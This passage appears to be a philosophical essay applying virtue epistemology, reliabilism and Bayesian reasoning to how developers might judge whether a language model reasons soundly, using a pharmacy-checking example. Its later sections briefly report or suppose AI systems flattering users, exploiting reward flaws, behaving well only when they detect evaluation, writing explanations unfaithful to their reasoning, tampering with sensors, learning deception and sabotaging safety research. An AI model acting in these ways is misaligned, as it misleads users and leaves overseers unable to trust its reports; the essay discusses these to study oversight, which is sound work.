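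Neither man is worth consulting on second-hand smoke, since both rely on the same outdated research. If they both learned that it was outdated, though, Gus would be the one to ask about the next question.

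## Arguments over whether good reasoning needs a stable character

Gus is worth consulting because he is generally careful, but it is less clear whether this makes any single piece of his reasoning better. We call both people and particular acts careful, and philosophers disagree about which use is basic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), Aristotle and others hold that an act is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous disposition, while their opponents apply "virtuous" first to individual desires and actions.

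Thomas Hurka argues in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions* (2006) that an act can be virtuous or vicious without coming from a stable disposition. In one of his examples, an onlooker sees a man kick a dog, evidently just for the pleasure of hurting it. She would call the kick vicious, and not only "on condition that it issued from a stable disposition to give similar kicks". If her companion gives $20 to a homeless person out of concern for that person, he has acted generously, whether or not he often does so. Hurka also describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and says it would be obnoxious of a committee to refuse him a medal because the act might have been out of character.

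These judgements depend on the person's motive at the time, and much the same seems true of a single careful inference. Suppose a pharmacist usually skims, but today she opens the interaction file because she wants to be sure about one pair of drugs. On Hurka's view, she has checked carefully despite her past skimming.

### Reading a motive

Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, think this separates the act from the person too sharply. They change the first example so that the onlooker knows the man well and is sure there is nothing vicious in him. She would now wonder whether he felt threatened by the dog, whether he was in a normal state of mind, or whether she had misjudged him all along. They also imagine a committee that awards the soldier his medal but puts on record that it implies nothing about whether he is a brave person, which seems as strange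 as refusing him the medal.

The onlooker's puzzlement shows that knowing someone's character helps us identify their motive, but not that the viciousness of the kick depends on character. Similarly, a patient's medical history helps a doctor diagnose a fracture without being part of the fracture. If we learn that the pharmacist is usually careless, we may wonder whether she was careful only because an inspector was watching. Once we are sure that she wanted to get the answer right, Hurka can say that there is nothing more to ask.

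Luvisotto and Roessler have a better argument, about what it takes to understand a motive at all. They borrow a puzzle from Thomas Nagel. Someone accepts a job, and we explain her choice by citing the reasons in favour, such as the higher salary. If she had declined, we would have cited the reasons against, such as the heavier teaching load. The reasons alone don't explain why she accepted rather than declined. Fred Schueler answers that her character does, because a slightly greedy person gives more weight to salary. Similarly, the pharmacist had a reason to open the file, since she might be wrong, and a reason not to, since there was a queue. When we say she opened it because she wanted to be sure, we are already saying something about which reasons carry weight with her.

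This may not bring in much character. Luvisotto and Roessler call what it reveals an "evaluative orientation", which they say can be patchy, fragile and short-lived. They quote Montaigne, who found himself by turns bashful and insolent, truthful and lying. On their view, one generous act shows only that a person "can be" generous. They also leave open whether Schueler's point holds for every action or only for finely balanced choices. So even if they are right, the pharmacist only needs to care more about accuracy than about the queue today, whether or not she would check next week.

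The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone after one observed action, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons. For example, a pharmacist who opens patients' files fifty times in a row may do so only because she knows her manager reads the access log.

### Building a trait out of acts

Act-first responsibilism applies Hurka's order of explanation to intellectual virtue. It defines the virtuous act first. Someone performs an act of open-mindedness, for example, if and only if

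- their main motive is to get at the truth, which includes wanting knowledge or understanding, and
- because of that motive, they do what open-mindedness aims at, such as giving an opposing view a fair hearing.

Suppose a speaker at a public meeting argues for cutting welfare programmes to reduce the deficit. A listener who dislikes the idea asks how the cuts would help, because he wants to understand her reasoning. He has acted open-mindedly, even if he never does it again. If he had listened only because he was afraid to interrupt, he would have done the right thing without acting virtuously.

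A person then has the trait of open-mindedness if and only if they perform such acts in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. Traits are therefore a matter of degree, and they can be narrow. A scholar can be conscientious about Camus but careless about Foucault. The trait also covers what someone would do in situations that never arise, so a record of what they have done is only a sample of the behavior that matters.

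On this view, a trait is normally based on two dispositions, one to want the truth and one to act as the virtue requires. A person can have one without the other. A scientist may want the truth but never get round to listening to her critics, while a debating coach may give every opposing view a fair hearing out of professional routine. Neither is open-minded in the full sense, because the desire for truth has to cause the fair hearing. People acquire the virtue by strengthening this connection until the desire reliably leads to the act. But since the theory starts from the act, someone can perform a virtuous act without having either disposition.

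Act-first responsibilism has an advantage over theories that start with character. Experiments in social psychology suggest that trivial features of a situation can change how people behave, which makes it doubtful that many people have broad traits such as honesty. Narrow traits are more plausible but less impressive. Abrol Fairweather observes that a person who is honest at work, but not with friends, family or strangers, hardly deserves praise for honesty. Act-first responsibilists answer that we value dispositions because of the acts they lead to, so praising an act is not second-rate. They add that we admire a physicist who is thorough only in her experiments.

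This answer works well for praise but less well for prediction. If thoroughness in experiments is a separate trait from thoroughness in reading contracts, knowing that a reasoner has one is little help in predicting whether it has the other. Someone also still has to decide which possible situations are "relevant", the difficulty that the example of Jones and his luminous frisbee raised for reliabilists.

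### Responding to reasons

Requiring a desire for truth also causes problems if we use this requirement to explain justification. Ernest Sosa points out that hedge fund managers and waste disposal engineers learn a great deal in an ordinary working day, although they want the relevant truths only because they are useful. An assassin may investigate his victim's whereabouts impeccably in order to commit the murder. William Alston objects more simply that someone who glimpses a red book on a table knows it is there without having been moved by any love of truth.

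Sylvan (2020), in *Responsibilism within Reason*, accepts these objections but argues that they count against only optional parts of responsibilism. Sylvan drops the demands for a stable character and a desire for truth, and keeps only respect for truth, which a thinker shows by responding to evidence. On this account, a belief is justified if and only if it conforms to the reasons the person possesses and this conformity manifests a disposition to respond to reasons of that kind. The reasons are typically facts that indicate the truth, and a person possesses them by seeing, remembering or otherwise having access to them. The fund manager, the assassin and the person who sees the book can all meet this standard.

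The disposition can be very narrow. John Greco describes a poor maths student who uses a correct algorithm by accident. Greco thinks the student lacks a reliable character, but Sylvan says the student instead lacks sensitivity to the reasons for using that algorithm. A weak student who understands long division but little else can have a justified belief about the answer to a long division problem. A theory that required good mathematical character would wrongly deny this.

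Sylvan's condition resembles the evidentialists' idea of a well-founded belief, since both require the person to believe something because of the evidence. It mainly adds a disposition, which concerns what the person would have believed if the reasons had been different. A developer could test a model for this disposition by changing one row of an interaction table from "safe" to "dangerous" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. The answer should change if the model bases it on the table, but not if the model bases it on the sound of the drug names. The test takes more than one run, but all the runs are variants of a single task, so they provide little evidence about whether the model is generally careful.

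Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also judges beliefs by the dispositions they manifest, but she puts more weight on how those dispositions perform in other cases. In *Unreasonable Knowledge* (2010) she argues that someone can know something and still be unreasonable to believe it. For example, a woman sees that a wall is red. A trustworthy colleague then tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are lighting it, but she goes on believing that it is red. She may still know that it is, because she sees it in good light. But a disposition to ignore such warnings would lead her into many errors in other cases, so her belief is unreasonable even though ignoring the warning does no harm here.

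On both accounts, we can't fully assess one inference without asking what the reasoner would do in other cases. This supports looking beyond the single answer, but it is much weaker than requiring virtue in the responsibilists' sense. Sylvan explicitly denies that justification requires open-mindedness or intellectual courage.

### The ornithologist's ear

Skill raises a different problem for anyone who thinks only evidence matters. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, describes two birdwatchers who hear a call in the brush. Both recognise that it sounds like a predatory bird. Neil, a novice, infers that it is one. Ed, an expert ornithologist, infers only that it is either a predator or a bird that mimics other birds. Both conclusions seem reasonable, and the difference between them seems to come from Ed's skill.

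An evidentialist can easily explain this case. Ed and Neil have different evidence, because Ed knows that a call like this comes from either a predator or a mimic, and Neil doesn't. Kearl accepts this explanation of the case but objects that not all skill in reasoning can consist of extra evidence, because people need some basic skills before they can learn anything from evidence.

Moe has watched someone draw 99 of the 100 balls in an urn, and all 99 were black. His most trusted colleagues then wrongly convince him that this doesn't make it probable that the last ball is black. He still becomes more confident that it is. Kearl doesn't claim that Moe is fully rational, since Moe's belief conflicts with what he thinks the evidence shows. But Moe is clearly able to reason from past cases to new ones, and he has reasoned in a way that his observations support. If that ability consisted in believing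 "if the first 99 are black, the last one probably is too", Moe would have lost it when his colleagues persuaded him.

A reasoner needs the ability to draw inferences, and adding more beliefs can't supply it. If each inference needed a further belief to justify it, using that belief would require another, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made this point in 1895 with a dialogue in which a tortoise keeps asking Achilles for one more premise.

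Two people who see the same draws can reach different conclusions because they started with different assumptions. Suppose one person starts out treating every number of black balls from 0 to 100 as equally likely. After 99 black draws, the probability that the last ball is black is 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 99%. For someone who starts out treating each ball's colour as the result of a separate toss of a fair coin, the probability is still 50%. Kearl notes that on some probabilistic theories, starting points like these encode a person's standards for what counts as evidence and are not themselves further evidence.

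Evidentialists could reply that a person's evidence is their whole mental state, including their skills. Kearl thinks the skill would then be "idle" as evidence. Being able to reason from past cases doesn't make it more probable that the last ball is black. The skill seems more like something a person needs before the draws can support any conclusion.

If Kearl is right, evidentialists have to give up the claim that only evidence matters to justification, but not much else. They can still hold that two people whose minds are alike right now are equally justified, because a skill is part of how someone's mind is now. Ed's years in the field matter because they trained his ear.

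### Only the present state

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss have each developed this thought into a general theory, usually called time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person at a single moment. On Moss's version, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015), a person's mental states at a moment determine what it is rational for them to believe and do at that moment, and no facts about rationality are more basic than these. We can still call someone a rational person, but this only summarizes how rational they are at various times.

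Past conduct therefore matters only through what it has left in the mind, such as memories, skills, or an awareness of having skipped half the reading. Craig, who refused to read the books about the age of the earth, is worse off if he remembers refusing them. If he has forgotten, and the refusal has left no other trace in his mind, it doesn't affect what he should believe now.

The theory changes the usual rule for learning from evidence. That rule says that after learning E, a person's new confidence in a hypothesis H should equal their old confidence in H on the supposition that E is true:

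P_new(H) = P_old(H given E).

The right-hand side refers to the person's past opinions. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) Hedden replaces these with a fixed starting point, P*, which is the same for every rational thinker:

P_now(H) = P*(H given all the evidence the person has now).

The two rules give the same result for a thinker who starts from P* and never loses any evidence. They differ when someone forgets why they believed something. The usual rule gives that person no reason to become less confident, whereas under Hedden's rule their confidence should depend on whatever evidence remains.

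In one argument, Hedden imagines a machine that scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her elsewhere. If people ought to stay consistent with their own earlier opinions, what each copy should believe depends on whether she is the same person as the original. Hedden finds it implausible that anyone has to settle that question to know what the copies should believe, since both have the same memories and evidence. The case is less fanciful for language models, because developers routinely run many copies of one model at once.

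Defenders of cross-time norms can reply with the example of a juror who keeps changing her mind. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous enough to permit any level of confidence in the defendant's guilt between 40% and 70%. She is at 40% on Monday, 70% on Tuesday and 40% again on Wednesday, without learning anything or thinking further. Each day's opinion is permissible, but something has surely gone wrong over the three days. On Tuesday she would also pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the defendant is guilty, and on Wednesday she would sell it back for 40 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not the defendant is guilty.

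Hedden can hold that evidence always permits only one level of confidence, as his single starting point implies, but many philosophers find this hard to believe. The loss of 30 cents is less troubling than it looks, because a married couple could lose the same amount between them if one spouse stayed at 70% confidence and the other at 40%, and neither would be irrational.

The stronger reply is that reasoning takes time. Abelard Podgorski argues in *Rational Delay* (2017) that people need time to respond to new information, so norms of rationality should govern how they change their minds. Suppose one student works through a proof over an afternoon, while another gets the same belief, and the same apparent memory of proving it, from a blow to the head. Their minds end up alike, so a time-slice theorist must say that their beliefs are equally rational. But only the first student has reasoned,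 and a theory of rationality whose basic norms don't account for that difference seems to leave out reasoning.

Time-slice theorists can accept that the first student did something better and still hold that the two beliefs are equally rational. Their theory then explains rational belief, but good reasoning needs a separate explanation. The example gives anyone who also wants to judge reasoning grounds for considering the student's afternoon, but not the student's whole year.

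### What a model would need

Crediting a model with intellectual virtues is easiest if only behaviour counts. In *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, Van Eyghen (2025) argues that on a functional reading, where having a virtue means behaving like a virtuous human, algorithms can probably surpass people in unbiased perception and in avoiding stereotypes. He expects people to keep an advantage in other virtues, such as intellectual autonomy.

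Even then, someone has to choose the right behaviour. *The Polite Liar* illustrates this with a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states every answer with no sign of doubt, it misleads its readers, and a humble person wouldn't talk that way. A test of the confidence scores alone wouldn't detect this.

A deeper worry is that similar behaviour can have very different sources. Nomy Arpaly, whom Luvisotto and Roessler quote, remarks that a well-drilled soldier may be as steadily disposed to defend his city as a brave one, but that drilled actions don't express courage. Training a model to open the file every time looks much like drilling a soldier.

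Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, tried to include the missing element in a definition of knowledge. In their virtue-based sense, a model knows something only if it is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief is "motivated only by truthfulness". This is stricter than act-first responsibilism, which requires truth to be the main motive. They say it is an open question how to test for this. Their suggestions include tracing answers to training data and looking inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. These methods might show what an answer is based on, which matters to whether it is well-founded, but it's hard to see how they would reveal a motive. Fierro and colleagues note that if concrete tests are required, the virtue-based definition may reduce to one that requires only justification.

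Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, asks for much more. Zare's subject is emotional character, which Aristotle understood as a settled disposition to feel and act well, and the proposal has three conditions:

- Some internal variable must matter to the system's own continued functioning. A system can ignore a sentence that describes a flat battery, but it cannot ignore a flat battery.
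- Past episodes must change how the system evaluates new ones. Looking them up in a log is not enough.
- An integrated model of itself must tie this history to lasting values, which a new prompt can't simply replace.

Language models on their own do not meet these conditions, according to Zare, though they do have internal representations of emotions that affect their behaviour. When researchers altered such representations in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, they changed how often it flattered users or exploited flaws in its reward. Something inside a model may therefore play part of the role of a motive, but influencing behaviour is still far from caring about the truth.

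Not all of Zare's conditions seem to apply to intellectual virtue. Regret requires a past of one's own and shame requires a self that others can see, but checking a table carefully seems to require neither. The first condition looks especially doubtful, because a careful pharmacist checks for the patient's sake, not for her own survival. A defender could answer that nothing, including the patient's safety, can matter to a system that has no stakes of its own. That would be a claim about what caring is, and it needs more support than the observation that human caring grew out of bodily needs.

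Zare's warning about evidence is more widely useful. A model may give an acceptable answer because of a stable value, because it has detected signs that it is being evaluated, or because a shortcut earned reward in training. To distinguish these causes, Zare proposes disturbing a model's internal states for a sustained period, then stopping and checking whether the model returns to its earlier pattern. The test should also include a second model that behaves identically under evaluation but was produced differently, for instance by a prompt. Even a clear recovery wouldn't show virtue, since a vice can be just as stable.

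Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) take a more practical line in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They consider systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input and affect what people believe. They argue that such systems should be competent, which includes being able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. The systems should also be falsifiable, meaning that they faithfully explain how they reached a conclusion and say what would overturn it. Lastly, they should behave in epistemically virtuous ways, such as being truthful, humble about the limits of their knowledge, and ready to revise their views. The researchers say that agents that reliably behave in these ways do what a virtuous human does, "regardless of their internal states".

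Yet Marchal and colleagues also complain that present agents are not truth-seeking, because they pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else. An agent may check that a citation exists only because its reward depends on it. Sosa's fund manager has similar motives, and he still knows things. If behaviour is all that matters, it is not obvious why an agent's reasons for pursuing accuracy should matter. They probably matter because they affect what the agent will do when accuracy no longer serves its other goals. Marchal and colleagues worry that agents working with other agents might learn that deception is the best way to reach their goals.

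### Regularities without motives

If models have stable patterns of reasoning but nothing that counts as a motive, some of the judgments philosophers make about human reasoners would still apply to them.

| Verdict on a model | What the verdict requires | Does it survive without motives? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports its answer | Evidence that the model has | Yes |
| Its answer rests on the evidence | The evidence actually produces the answer | Yes |
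| Its answer manifests a disposition to respond to reasons | The answer would change if the reasons did | Yes, if responding to reasons needs no motive |
| Its check was a virtuous act | A desire for truth at the time | No |
| It has the trait of carefulness, on the act-first view | Enough virtuous acts across possible situations | No |
| It has carefulness in the functional sense | Behaviour like that of a careful person | Yes |

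Act-first responsibilism makes virtue harder to attain for a model without motives, even though it doesn't require a virtuous act to come from a stable character. If none of the model's checks is a virtuous act, then checking regularly doesn't amount to virtue either. The entry for responding to reasons is less certain than it looks, because Sylvan applies virtue terms only to subjects capable of epistemic responsibility. Sylvan explains that capacity as an ability to respond to reasons, so whether a model has it depends on how much "responding" involves.

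If a model has no motive to get its answers right, praise and blame no longer apply to it, but most practical criticism still does. A developer can still say that the pharmacy model should have opened the file, meaning that a good procedure includes opening it. But the developer loses a basis for predicting what the model will do. If we know that a pharmacist wants her answers to be right, we have some reason to expect her to check even when nobody is reading the access log. Someone would have to test the model under those conditions to find out whether it checks.

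## Probability arguments for looking beyond the correct answer

Knowing how a model tends to reason helps a developer predict what it will do next. It is less obvious why this matters for a correct answer the model has already given. Plato raised the problem in the *Meno*. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way, yet most people think knowledge is better.

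The problem is especially awkward for process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. A simple version defines knowledge as true belief produced by such a process. Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares a belief to a cup of espresso. A reliable machine is valuable because good espresso is valuable, but a good cup tastes no better for having come from one. Likewise, a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable process.

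Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set the argument out in three steps:

- Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
- If a belief is already true, coming from a reliable process does not make it more valuable.
- So knowledge is no more valuable than a true belief from an unreliable process.

Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. The second step depends on the assumption that acquiring true beliefs is all that matters in inquiry. A developer who uses only outcome scores takes a similar position. If the pharmacy model correctly answers "safe", the fact that it opened the file doesn't make the answer any safer for the patient.

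Zagzebski's argument also applies to virtues and skills. Even a source that is valuable in its own right doesn't improve its product, so if thinkers produce beliefs the way machines produce coffee, a careful character adds nothing to a true belief. Zagzebski rejects that comparison and treats believing as more like acting, since a good motive, such as love of truth, can make an act better. This solution doesn't apply to a model that has no motives, so its developer needs some other reason to care how the model reached a correct answer.

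### What a good source predicts

Goldman and Olsson reply that a reliable source makes further true beliefs more likely. If a good machine made today's espresso and is still in the kitchen tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. In their version of the journey to Larissa, a driver relies on a navigation system at two forks in the road. The system gives the right direction at the first fork, either because it is reliable or by luck. The driver has the same true belief in both cases but is better off with the reliable system, because there is another fork ahead. If the reliable system is right 95% of the time and the other only guesses, the driver has a 95% chance of taking the right road at the second fork with the reliable system and a 50% chance with the other.

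The reply depends on four conditions:

- The same type of problem comes up again.
- The method is still available when it does.
- The person tends to use the method again if it caused no trouble the first time.
- A method that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in similar ones.

Goldman and Olsson think these conditions normally hold, and conclude that knowledge is normally more valuable than mere true belief. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that knowledge should always be more valuable. A developer can accept the weaker conclusion but has to check each condition. Pharmacists ask about pairs of drugs every day, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second fails if the developer replaces the model or the pharmacy loses access to the file.

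The third condition works differently for models. A driver who arrived safely has a reason to trust the navigation system again, but a model with fixed weights and no record of past conversations learns nothing from one answer to the next. It will reuse a method only if it already had a stable tendency to use it. Training can create such a tendency by rewarding correct answers, but the rewards may reinforce a lucky shortcut as well as a sound method. Shortcuts are most likely to fail the fourth condition, because they often work only on problems like those in training.

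Olsson (2009, *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*) accepts that reliability doesn't make the true belief itself any better. In his view, the person's whole state has extra value, but only as a sign of more true beliefs to come. He compares this "indicator value" to that of a good medical test result, which is a sign of the patient's health but doesn't cause it. A process score justified in this way is therefore a prediction about other answers.

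Olsson considers the objection that a false belief from a reliable method would be an equally good sign of future accuracy. He answers that a false belief may discourage people from using the method, as when a usually reliable navigation system sends a driver down a dead-end street, and that a true belief also has a value of its own. But a developer who wants to predict accuracy can accept the objection. If a model faithfully follows a table with an undetectable misprint, it gets a wrong answer, yet its method is still a good sign for its accuracy on the next thousand pairs of drugs.

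Joachim Horvath raises a harder objection: most people have several ways of forming beliefs. Suppose a woman learns something by looking, but could have asked an unreliable acquaintance instead. If she had asked him and he had happened to be right, her eyesight would be just as good, so her chances of forming more true beliefs seem no worse. Olsson replies that she would then be likely to ask him again.

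That depends on how consistently she chooses her methods. If a pharmacy model opens the file for 99 pairs in 100 and gets lucky on the one it skips, it is very likely to get the next pair right, but much less likely if it never opens the file. Unless we know roughly how consistent the model is, we can infer little about its later answers from a single skipped check. The same uncertainty affects Goldman and Olsson's claims about people. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) try to fill gaps in the support for the four conditions in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*.

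Goldman prefers a second reply, which he and Olsson also develop in their paper. When a type of process regularly leads to something good, people often come to value the process for its own sake. For example, we value good motives even when the resulting act goes wrong, perhaps because such motives usually lead to good acts. This doesn't always happen, since nobody thinks headache relief is better because it came from an aspirin. The reply may explain why people admire careful reasoning even when it makes no difference to the answer. But it is a hypothesis about what people value, so a developer would still need to find out whether careful reasoning leads to more correct answers.

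### Two methods with the same score

Suppose a model always uses one of two methods, and its developer thinks each is equally likely. The sound method gets 95% of tasks right, whether they are familiar or new. The shortcut gets 95% of familiar tasks right but only 50% of new ones. The developer can revise the odds after each observation with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(observation given sound method) / P(observation given shortcut).

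A correct answer to a familiar task multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1. They stay even after one such answer, and after a thousand. The model's expected accuracy on new tasks therefore stays at

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%.

Now suppose the developer reads one trace, and that traces look sound 80% of the time under the sound method and 20% of the time under the shortcut. If this trace looks sound, the odds rise to 0.80/0.20, or 4 to 1 in favour of the sound method. Expected accuracy on new tasks becomes

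0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

The same calculation gives the effect of other observations, each starting from even odds.

| What the developer observes | Odds, sound method to shortcut | Expected accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of correct answers to familiar tasks | 1 to 1 | 72.5% |
| One trace that looks sound | 4 to 1 | 86% |
| One trace that looks unsound | 1 to 4 | 59% |
| Two independent traces that look sound | 16 to 1 | 92.4% |
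| One correct answer to a new task | 1.9 to 1 | 79.5% |
| One wrong answer to a new task | 1 to 10 | 54.1% |

Reading a trace doesn't improve the model. The trace will look sound half the time (86%) and unsound the other half (59%), which averages to the original 72.5%. The developer benefits because they can act on the difference, for instance by choosing among several models or keeping a doubtful one away from new tasks.

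Even this benefit disappears if traces look equally good under both methods. If the shortcut also produces sound-looking traces 80% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 0.80/0.80 and stay even. This could happen if a model has learned to write tidy explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. The two traces in the table count as separate evidence only because they are independent, given the method. If both look sound because the model writes in a confident style, the second adds little to the first.

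Outcomes can also be very informative if the tasks are new. On 20 new tasks, the sound method would get about 19 right and the shortcut about 10, which would usually be enough to tell which one the model used without reading a trace. The case for reading traces is therefore strongest when new tasks with known answers are scarce.

Horvath's objection matters here because the example also assumes that the model always uses the same method. If the model instead picks a method at random for each task, a sound-looking trace is evidence only about the answer it came with, so expected accuracy on the next new task stays at 72.5%.

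### Which process?

The calculation depended on the assumption that the developer can say what counts as one method and which tasks are alike. Goldman and Olsson make a similar assumption when they refer to further true beliefs "of a similar kind". In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) return to the difficulty they had raised with the example of Jones and his luminous frisbee, and argue that reliabilists have no principled way to resolve it.

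In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree near the house. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so only the types they belong to can have success rates. One type is recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is very reliable. Another is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually fails. The events belong to this second type too because the window glass is solid, even though Smith can see through it.

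Conee and Feldman say that a solution must follow a general principle. Otherwise reliabilists could decide first which beliefs are justified and then pick a type with a suitable success rate. The principle must also give plausible verdicts without covertly relying on another theory. If the only two types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", the result would amount to evidentialism.

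They consider whether the relevant type is the thinker's habit of mind. This would suit habit scoring, but Smith may be using several habits at once, such as concentrating, recalling which trees grow locally and counting the points on a leaf. If she happens to notice a cardinal on a branch, she may be using no habit. One habit can also lead to both justified and unjustified beliefs. Someone who always judges a philosophy paper's theme from its last paragraph will do well when the author states the theme there and badly otherwise.

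Very narrow types fail differently. Suppose a pattern of notches appears only on elm leaves. An expert sees the pattern and recognises an elm. A numerologist counts the same notches, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If the relevant type covers only cases with exactly this input and this conclusion, both methods count as perfectly reliable. The numerologist resembles a model whose shortcut happens to work on every familiar example.

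In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes that cognitive psychology already supplies most of what reliabilists need. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. The same task can be done by different algorithms. For example, one can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by adding one number to itself repeatedly, or by the digit-by-digit method that children learn at school. Parameters are general psychological variables that affect how an algorithm runs, such as attention or mood. On Lyons's account, two beliefs come from the same type of process if and only if they share both the algorithms and the parameter values.

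Lyons also has to stop types from becoming so narrow that each covers a single case. Recognising dogs and recognising cats count as one algorithm if nobody could damage the mechanism for one without also damaging the other. A variable counts as a parameter only if psychological laws describe its effects, so drunkenness may be a parameter but the day of the week is not.

This explains the numerologist's mistake, which is to use a different algorithm from the expert's, even when their answers agree. It also makes the two methods in the worked example more concrete. A model that has memorised the product of every pair of two-digit numbers will match one that multiplies digit by digit on those products, but not on larger ones such as 347 × 862.

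But an algorithm doesn't have a single success rate, because it may do well on some inputs and badly on others. The shortcut, for example, succeeds 95% of the time on one set of tasks and 50% on another. Lyons treats which environment to measure reliability in as a separate problem and leaves it open. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán proposes computational reliabilism, a theory that would justify trust in software by its reliability instead of by explanations of its inner workings. Anyone who applies such a theory still has to say what the algorithm is reliable at.

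A developer who scores a habit should therefore specify a procedure, the conditions that affect it and a range of tasks. "Checks its work" specifies none of these. A better description would be "retrieves the entry for both drugs before answering, when the file is available and the prompt is short, for any pair that a high-street pharmacist might ask about". Even this describes behaviour rather than an algorithm, since one model might use the entry it retrieves and another might ignore it. Researchers have also had much less time to find out which variables affect reasoning in language models than psychologists have had with humans.

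Being this specific doesn't reveal which type determines whether an answer is justified, so it doesn't settle Conee and Feldman's objection to reliabilism. Predicting accuracy is a more modest aim. Two developers can describe the same model's habits differently and then see whose description better predicts its accuracy on new tasks. They need to choose their descriptions before they see the results. Otherwise, they could do what Conee and Feldman warn against and pick, for every success, a type that makes the model look reliable.

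### Work that nobody can check

The swamping problem arises only when an answer is already known to be true. When nobody knows whether an answer is true, the reliability of its source is a reason to believe it, and also evidence about whether later answers from that source will be true.

Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, uses this kind of case to argue for supervising how AI systems reach their results. Developers can quickly find out whether a recommended video kept someone watching, but not whether a thirty-year forecast, a policy decision or a piece of theoretical research was right. Ought proposes breaking such tasks into steps that people understand and supervising each step directly. For instance, a system that reviews the evidence on iron supplements could clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the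 rest.

Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of justified trust without a known outcome. Engineers expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its parts were well-understood modules. The example is good, but it still depends partly on outcomes. Engineers understand a motor or a hinge largely because they have tested motors and hinges, so they lacked a result only for the complete telescope.

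Ought also argues that supervising steps is safer. Outcome measures are usually stand-ins for what people want, and for a capable enough system, tampering with a sensor might be easier than doing the job. One reader replied that developers would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its final score, even if this made the steps harder to understand. Ought concedes much of this. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and did much better on standard benchmarks.

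Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, on using AI to study how to make AI systems safe, uses "process" more broadly. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and try to follow the claims, which is output-focused evaluation, or consider its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused evaluation. Under this definition, a trace can be used for either kind of evaluation. A reader who checks each step of a proof is evaluating an output, while one who treats the proof as a sign of how the model usually works is evaluating the process behind it. Habit scoring is process-focused in this sense.

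Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence, because a liar's story would then look sound about as often as an honest man's. Carlsmith adds that researchers reading a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and that such evidence may be harder to get with AI systems.

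In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explain why reading the output may not be enough. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a future AI system. Recognising a bus in a photograph doesn't qualify, because people do it well even though they can't state the criteria. If developers use human approval to train AI systems to do research that involves these flawed judgements, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

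They argue that these mistakes could lead a developer to release a dangerous system even if no AI is deliberately sabotaging the research. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until later experiments and theory corrected them. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get the chance to correct that mistake. Carlsmith is somewhat more optimistic, because much safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well, and AI systems could use that research to improve methods for evaluating the rest.

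Pieces of research that are each sound can also lead to an unsound conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system is safe but all rely on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. Ten independent results would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten repeats of what is effectively one result would only double them. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share errors, because the copies have the same weights and training data.

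Scoring the steps does not avoid these difficulties, since someone has to judge the steps. Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to break a hard judgement into easier ones, and point out that experts will still disagree about some of the parts. One such part might be how relevant a particular experiment is to the system under review. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

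### Testing the standard itself

Anyone who uses a process standard for such work needs some reason to think it identifies good work. In the worked example, the whole benefit came from knowing that traces look sound 80% of the time under one method and 20% under the other. Nobody can learn those rates just by reading traces, so a developer has to find cases where the method, or its accuracy, is known in some other way.

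Deductive proof is an exception, because a logician can show that certain rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A program can apply a process standard by checking every step against those rules, without anyone knowing in advance whether the theorem is true. But no comparable rules determine how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about the next.

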